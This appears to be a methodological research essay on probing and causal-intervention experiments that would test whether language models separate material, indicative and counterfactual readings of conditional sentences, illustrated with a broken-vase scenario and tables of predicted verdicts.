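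A probe for conditionals could exploit the wording, so the control should give each wording a random label. "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" always has the label "counterfactual" in the real task and one fixed, randomly chosen label in the control. The control exposes the flaw in the three-way classifier, because a probe that recognises the wording will be right every time in both tasks, and its selectivity will be zero.

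*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a second control. Its probes predicted success or failure from activations at different positions in a text. Because success rates differed by position, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other connection. AUROCs were higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for conditionals would be to shuffle labels among sentences with the same wording. But in the three-way task those sentences all have the same label, so the shuffle would change nothing unless the task were redesigned so that labels vary while the wording stays the same.

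*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks drops substantially when the model has random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault.

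An untrained model is another useful comparison because it passes on information about the words without having learned what they mean. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word representations. The two differed more in selectivity, at 31.4 and 20.6 points.

The last baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. A bag-of-words classifier counts the words and ignores their order. Garg calls the score that such simple information allows the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The useful quantity is

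(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that scores 0.8 is halfway between a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1. For the three-way classifier with the usual wordings, the floor is 1, so no probe could score higher.

### From "which form?" to "which verdict?"

The solution is to train the probe to predict the verdict, a number that changes with the story's facts while the wording stays the same. In the vase case, we can vary the probability *p* that Ana broke the vase and the probability *q* that Ben would have broken it if she hadn't. But as long as everyone knows the vase is broken, varying these probabilities doesn't change the indicative verdicts unless *p* is 1, so a probe that recognised only the consequent would seem to follow the indicative rule.

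The experiment therefore needs a third number, *b*, the probability that the vase is broken. *p* is now the probability that Ana broke it given that it is broken. Ana broke it with probability *bp*, Ben broke it with probability *b*(1 − *p*), and it is intact with probability 1 − *b*. For "Ben did", the rules predict:

- material: *b*
- indicative: *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *bp*)
- counterfactual: *b*(1 − *p*) + *bpq*

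For "it is intact", the material prediction is 1 − *b*(1 − *p*), and the other two predictions are 1 minus the corresponding predictions for "Ben did". Each number takes two values, which gives eight versions of the story. The table shows the verdict on "Ben did" before the slash and the verdict on "it is intact" after it.

| *b* | *p* | *q* | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
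| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 0.07 / 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 / 0.60 | 1 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 / 0.60 | 1 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.79 |
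| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.51 |

The probe should be trained only on plain statements, such as "Ana broke it", "Ana didn't break it", "Ben broke it" and "the vase is intact", to predict how probable each one is. If it were trained on conditionals, it could learn a different rule for each wording. The training could follow the method in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the probability of a text from activations. The penalty chosen was the one that gave the smallest error on a held-out fifth of the data.

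The researcher then applies the finished probe to the conditionals without further training. Its output is the decoded verdict, and a second regression compares this with the three predictions:

decoded verdict = constant + *m* × material + *i* × indicative + *c* × counterfactual.

The researcher fits the regression separately for each wording. If a model treats "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" as an indicative, *i* should be close to 1, and *m* and *c* should be close to 0. The regression can separate the rules only because their predictions aren't too strongly correlated. Across the table's 16 cases, the material and indicative predictions correlate at 0.69, and the counterfactual prediction correlates with each of them at about 0.4.

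A model could match the material rule by copying numbers from the story. The rule gives *b* for "Ben did", and it gives *p* for "it is intact" whenever the vase is certainly broken. In the last two rows, however, the rule gives 0.80 for "it is intact", which a model can't copy because that number appears nowhere in the story.

The researcher should also repeat the regression with *q* in place of the counterfactual formula, because someone who takes "had" to convey that Ana did break the vase will answer *q*.

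### What does "or" suggest?

"Ana broke it or it is intact" states the material conditional outright, so we can use it to test the method. If the decoded verdict matches the material prediction for "or" but not for "if", the model treats the two differently. If it doesn't match even for "or", we can conclude very little from a mismatch for "if".

However, as in Grice's example about the pub and the library, the sentence also suggests that the speaker doesn't know which part is true. That is a strange thing to say when the vase is in pieces on the floor, so a model might give the sentence a low number. Reading "or" as "but not both" makes no difference, because Ana can't have broken a vase that is intact.

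One way to check for these effects is to replace the "or" sentence with "At least one of these is true: Ana broke it; it is intact", which has the same truth conditions but less of the suggestion. Another is to use the stories where nobody has looked at the vase, because both possibilities are open there and the "or" sentence sounds natural. If the model follows the material prediction only in these cases, the suggestion probably explains its low numbers in the others.

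### A small version of the experiment

The experiment needs 36 stories, the same number as Wimmer and Hörnig used. Other stories could replace the vase with a cake that somebody ate or a file that somebody deleted. The probe learns from 24 of the stories and is tested on the other 12.

| Set | How it is made up | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements for training | 24 stories × 8 random choices of numbers × 4 statements | 768 |
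| Conditionals and "or" sentences | 12 stories × 8 versions × 2 consequents × 9 wordings | 1,728 |
| Ben certainly did it | 12 stories × 2 consequents × 9 wordings | 216 |
| German conditionals | 12 stories × 8 versions × 2 consequents × 2 wordings | 384 |

This comes to 3,096 prompts, which take little compute to run on a model of moderate size. The researcher should calculate margins of error from the differences between the 12 test stories, since prompts from the same story aren't independent. Before applying the probe to conditionals, the researcher should use a further set of plain statements to check that it works on new stories.

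| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A classifier identifies the usual wordings, but the decoded verdicts follow none of the rules | The activations contain information about the grammar. There is no evidence of separate readings. |
| "Or" follows the material rule, "didn't" the indicative and "had" the counterfactual, and the other wordings agree | The model has three readings that don't depend on particular words. |
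| The same pattern appears only with the usual wordings | The readings depend on the grammar, or the model finds the other wordings hard to understand. |
| "Or" follows the material rule, and both "didn't" and "had" follow the indicative | The model supposes A but doesn't give up the fact that the vase is broken. |
| "Or" and "didn't" both follow the material rule | The model reads ordinary "if" materially, provided that copying can't explain the numbers. |
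| "Had" gets lower verdicts than "didn't" even when Ben certainly did it | The model responds to "had" itself, at least in part. |
| "Or" doesn't follow the material rule | The model or the probe fails on the simplest case, so the results can't rule out a material "if". |

If the result is mixed, with *i* and *c* both about 0.5 for the "had" sentences, the model might be averaging two rules, or using one rule in some stories and the other in the rest. Plotting the decoded verdicts story by story would show which.

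### Could the model compute a verdict and not use it?

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also raises the objection that a model may not use what a probe finds. The objection is serious here because *b*, *p* and *q* are all in the prompt, so a sufficiently flexible probe trained on conditionals could calculate all three verdicts even if the model had calculated none. A linear probe trained only on plain statements is much less able to do this. But the model could still represent a verdict of 0.07 in its middle layers and then write "100".

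Comparing the decoded verdict with the written answer would catch that case. If the two disagree, the answer doesn't simply restate the decoded verdict. If they agree, the decoded verdict may have produced the answer, or both may come from an earlier computation that the probe missed. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

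## What intervention would show that a model uses the distinction?

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers usually copy in activations from another prompt, because most random changes would just break the model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines this procedure, called an interchange intervention, using a base input and a source input. The experimenter runs the model on the source input and records part of its internal state, then runs the model on the base input with the recorded part replacing the corresponding part of its state.

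Their example is a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm compares the shapes in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results. Suppose the base is four pentagons, so the answer is "true", and the second pair in the source is a triangle and a square. If we copy only the result of the second comparison from the source into the base, the algorithm returns "false". If copying some part of a neural network's state has the same effect for many combinations of inputs, that part plays the role of the second comparison.

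An algorithm that matches a network in this way is a causal abstraction of it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The relevant part of a model needn't be a set of individual neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the shapes task whose neurons didn't correspond to the algorithm's steps until researchers rotated the axes of its activation space. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the axes until swapping the values along a few of them produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of search to the language model Alpaca.

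### The readings as algorithms

To use this method on conditionals, we must write each reading as an algorithm with intermediate steps. In the vase case, all three algorithms can use the same quantities: P(A), P(A and B), and *r*, the chance, in cases where Ana broke the vase, that B would have held without her. For "Ben did", *r* is 0.02.

The algorithms differ in how they treat cases where A is false. The material rule counts all of them in favour of the conditional, the indicative rule leaves them out, and the counterfactual rule counts a fraction *r* of them.

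| Reading | Last step | "Ben did" | After setting P(A) to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | P(A and B) + P(not-A) | 1 | 0.55 |
| Indicative | P(A and B) / P(A) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual | P(A and B) + *r* × P(not-A) | 0.069 | 0.06 |

The last column shows the answer each algorithm would give if an experimenter replaced P(A) with a value of 0.5 copied from another story and left P(A and B) and *r* unchanged. The material and indicative algorithms both give 1 before the swap, so the model's ordinary answer can't show which of the two it used. After the swap, their answers differ by 0.45.

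A model that applies one rule to every conditional would need only one of these algorithms, but a model that separates the readings would need several, plus an earlier step that chooses among them based on the sentence and its context. Of the two designs proposed below, the first tests for the result of that choice and the second tests the rules themselves. Since the verdicts are numbers, the experimenter should measure the average gap between the model's answers and each algorithm's predictions instead of counting exact matches.

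### Does the state carry the reading or the grammar?

In the first design, the base prompt contains "If Ana didn't break it, it is intact", with an indicative verdict of 0. The source prompt contains "If Ana hadn't broken it, it would be intact", with a counterfactual verdict of 0.93. Both prompts tell the same story and end with the same question. The experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from the source run into the base run. If that part encodes whether the conditional is indicative or counterfactual, the answer should rise from 0 towards 0.93.

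If the swap transfers only the grammar, the answer should stay at 0 but the model's wording should change. The experimenter can check the wording by repeating the swap on a prompt that ends with "If Ana didn't break it, it" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "would" as the next word.

The source's own answer is also 0.93, so the swap may just have copied that answer. The source should therefore come from another story with a different answer. Suppose either Dan or Eve deleted a file, and the probability that Dan did it is 0.6. If Dan did it, there is a 0.5 chance that Eve would have deleted it if he hadn't. The verdict on "If Dan hadn't deleted it, it would still exist" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The table shows what the model should answer about the vase after the swap.

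| What the swap carries over | "If Ana didn't break it, it is intact" |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the grammar | 0 |
| The counterfactual reading | 0.93 |
| The source's answer | 0.30 |
| The reading, and Eve's 0.5 in place of Ben's 0.02 | 0.48 |
| The reading, and Dan's 0.6 in place of Ana's 0.95 | 0.59 |

The experimenter should make the same swap with "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" as the base, where the counterfactual reading is expected to lower the answer from 1 to 0.07. A state that only made the model write larger numbers couldn't raise one answer and lower the other.

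Even the full pattern wouldn't prove that the copied activations encode the reading. Copying the activations for "hadn't" in the first layer amounts to editing the sentence. Later layers could then compute the reading from the new verb, and the answer would change even though the experimenter had copied only grammatical information.

Sentences with misleading wording can separate these cases. "If it turned out that Ana hadn't broken it, it would turn out to be intact" has counterfactual verbs but an indicative reading, so copying that reading should leave the answer at 0. "Rerun the evening, but suppose that Ana leaves the vase alone. Then it is intact" has no "had" or "would" but has a counterfactual reading, so copying that reading should raise the answer to 0.93.

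The experimenter also has to decide how much to copy. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that, for prompts of equal length, copying every position in a layer has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so the model would give the source's answer of 0.30. Copying too little may have only a small effect, because later layers can still draw on the base's words. In one of the paper's examples, two film reviews differed in two words, and copying the state at either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

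### Changing the facts instead of the sentence

The second design keeps the conditional the same and changes what the model represents about the story. Rewriting the numbers in the prompt would show that the answers depend on them in the right way. Copying the model's state from after the story can show whether it uses an internal estimate, such as the probability that Ana broke the vase.

The experimenter would first look for that estimate using plain statements. The probability that Ana broke it is 0.95 in the base story and 0.5 in the source. If a swap carries the estimate, the model's answer about "Ana broke it" should fall from 0.95 to 0.5, and its answer about "Ben broke it" should rise from 0.05 to 0.5, because exactly one of them did it.

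The experimenter then makes the same swap before each kind of conditional. In the table, the verdict before the slash is for "Ben did" and the verdict after it is for "it is intact".

| Swap | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 0.069 / 0.931 |
| Ana's probability from 0.95 to 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Ben's chance of stepping in from 0.02 to 0.9 | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 0.905 / 0.095 |
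| Vase broken from certain to 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 0.97 |

Changing Ana's probability affects only one material verdict but both counterfactual ones. Changing what Ben would have done affects only the counterfactual. Neither change affects the indicative.

A swap that had no effect would also leave the indicative verdicts unchanged, so those two rows can't confirm that a model uses the indicative rule. The last row can confirm it because the swap nearly exchanges the indicative verdicts.

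The effects may be much smaller than those in the table. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations towards "false", the probability of a later statement changed by at most about ten percentage points. The algorithms still give exact predictions for a partial change. If the swap only lowers the probability of "Ana broke it" from 0.95 to 0.8 and raises that of "Ben broke it" to 0.2, the material verdict on "it is intact" should be 0.8. The counterfactual verdicts should be 0.22 for "Ben would have" and 0.78 for "it would be intact".

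In this design, unlike the first, the experimenter chooses which part of the state to copy by looking only at plain statements, so the choice can't build in any of the three rules.

### Unnatural states

A swap combines parts of two states, and the result may be one that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states of one kind lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the circle. They also found unnatural states in real models using three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

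Some of these states are harmless because the unusual part does not affect later layers. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A swap could then raise the answer about the intact vase to 0.93 through a pathway that the model never uses when it processes a counterfactual.

One remedy is to keep the swapped states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the states more natural without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

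However, closeness to natural states may be a poor sign that a swap is safe. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful swaps depended on one. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than guessing at detecting those swaps (AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46). Swaps that used a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the other successful swaps.

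Their alternative test restricts each neuron later in the network to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

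For the vase, the natural runs would use prompts that the model answers with about 93 without any swap. If the answer after the swap drops back to 0 when later neurons are held within the ranges from those runs, the swap probably worked through a hidden pathway. If the answer stays at 93, that is some evidence against a hidden pathway, though the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron values.

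It is uncertain how often hidden pathways matter in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of Liu and Chen's successful swaps depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test on subject–verb agreement, but that test prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the information.

Using an ambiguous sentence, such as "If Ana had the key, she could open the cabinet", would also reduce the problem. If the sentence were placed in two contexts that give it different readings, swapping only the reading would produce a combination of words and reading that already occurs in ordinary text.

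### Misleading directions

A trained search can also find a direction that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units. The first copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third also copies the input. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it normally equals the third.

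For an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we replace the first state's component along the diagonal between the first two units with the second state's, the swap splits the difference of 2 in the first unit equally between those two units, giving (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which is the right answer, although the third unit hasn't changed.

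A similar mistake is possible with conditionals. One part of the model's state might record the word "had" without affecting the answer, while another part might never change but would raise the answer if it changed. A search that combined the two parts could raise the answer from 0 to 0.93 whenever the source contained "had".

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If most of the effect remained, that would be evidence against the illusion. Other researchers have disputed how often the illusion arises in practice, but the check takes little compute.

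Training can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a learned part of a state often changed the output more than copying the whole state at the same place. In one small model, copying a single direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt. The effects of the parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have the opposite effect.

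Most of the excess came from the training goal, which kept rewarding larger effects. Aiming for the change that the whole prompt produces removed most of it. The search for the reading should likewise aim for the predicted verdict, not the highest possible answer. The experimenter should also replace the whole state at the same place with the one from the counterfactual version of the same story, and report the result. If that moves the answer from 0 to 0.4 and changing only the learned part moves it to 0.9, the larger number isn't better evidence that the model uses the reading.

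### Can any algorithm fit any network?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general objection. It proves that if the map between a network's states and an algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, so even a perfect fit would be no evidence of how the network works. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and could lead to any output.

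The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The proof applies only when the network already gives the algorithm's normal outputs. A model that answers 1 to "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" doesn't give the counterfactual rule's output, so its ordinary answers are enough to reject the rule for that sentence. A model that answers 0.07 is harder to interpret. It might compute the counterfactual, or it might compute the indicative and then apply a learned correction for "had", and a flexible enough map could make either algorithm fit.

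Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. Simple linear maps also followed the model's performance more closely during its training, although they too sometimes scored higher than the model.

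For conditionals, this means using a linear map, training it on some stories and wordings, and testing it on others. Two controls would help to interpret the result:

- The same search on a copy of the model with random weights should fail.
- The same search should fail when the experimenter assigns a reading to each wording at random, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

If either control scores as well as the real test, the search is probably supplying the distinction itself.

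Geiger, Harding and Icard also list three conditions for saying that a state represents something: it must carry the relevant information, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Probes test the first condition, swaps test the second, and the model's mistakes could test the third. Suppose a model answers 1 to "Had Ana not broken it, Ben would have", apparently because it reads the sentence as an indicative. If the state represents the model's reading, copying the state from that run into the run on "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have", which the model reads correctly, should raise the answer from 0.07 to 1. Copying a state that only recorded the grammar should not raise it, since both sentences are grammatically counterfactual.

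### When the model chooses the reading in writing

Reasoning models make the search harder because the text they write before answering may determine which reading they use. The trace in which a model rewrote "if P, Q" as "not-P or Q" could be an example. If a trace like that determines the answer, the activations at the end of the question may not encode a reading yet, and editing activations just before the answer may be too late to change the reading.

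The simplest test changes the text instead of the activations. The experimenter asks about the indicative conditional, writes the first sentence of the model's reasoning, and lets the model continue. That sentence should contain no numbers, so that the model can't copy its answer from it. If the sentence determines which reading the model uses, the answers should match those in the table.

| First sentence of the reasoning | "Ben did" | "it is intact" |
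|---|---|---|
| "Suppose that Ana didn't break it, and keep everything else we know for certain." | 1 | 0 |
| "Imagine that Ana had left the vase alone, and work out what would have happened." | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| "This is true if Ana broke it or if the second part is true." | 1 | 0.95 |

The model may notice that the sentence doesn't match the question and correct it, so answers of 1 and 0 after the second sentence would have two explanations. The rest of the trace might show which is right. The opposite result is also ambiguous, because the model may treat the supplied sentence as an instruction. The experimenter can reduce this problem by using sentences that the model wrote in response to other stories.

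A second test swaps activations at the end of the question and varies whether the model can change its written reasoning. The experimenter first copies in activations from the counterfactual reading and lets the model reason freely. The experimenter then repeats the swap but makes the model keep the reasoning it wrote without the swap, up to its answer.

If the answer changes only when the model can write new reasoning, the state affects the answer through the text. If the answer also changes when the old reasoning stays in place, the state affects it in some other way too, and the written reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached it. This comparison would be useless if the old reasoning already stated the answer, because the model could just repeat it. The experimenter should therefore cut the old reasoning off after the model has chosen a rule but before it has calculated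 anything.
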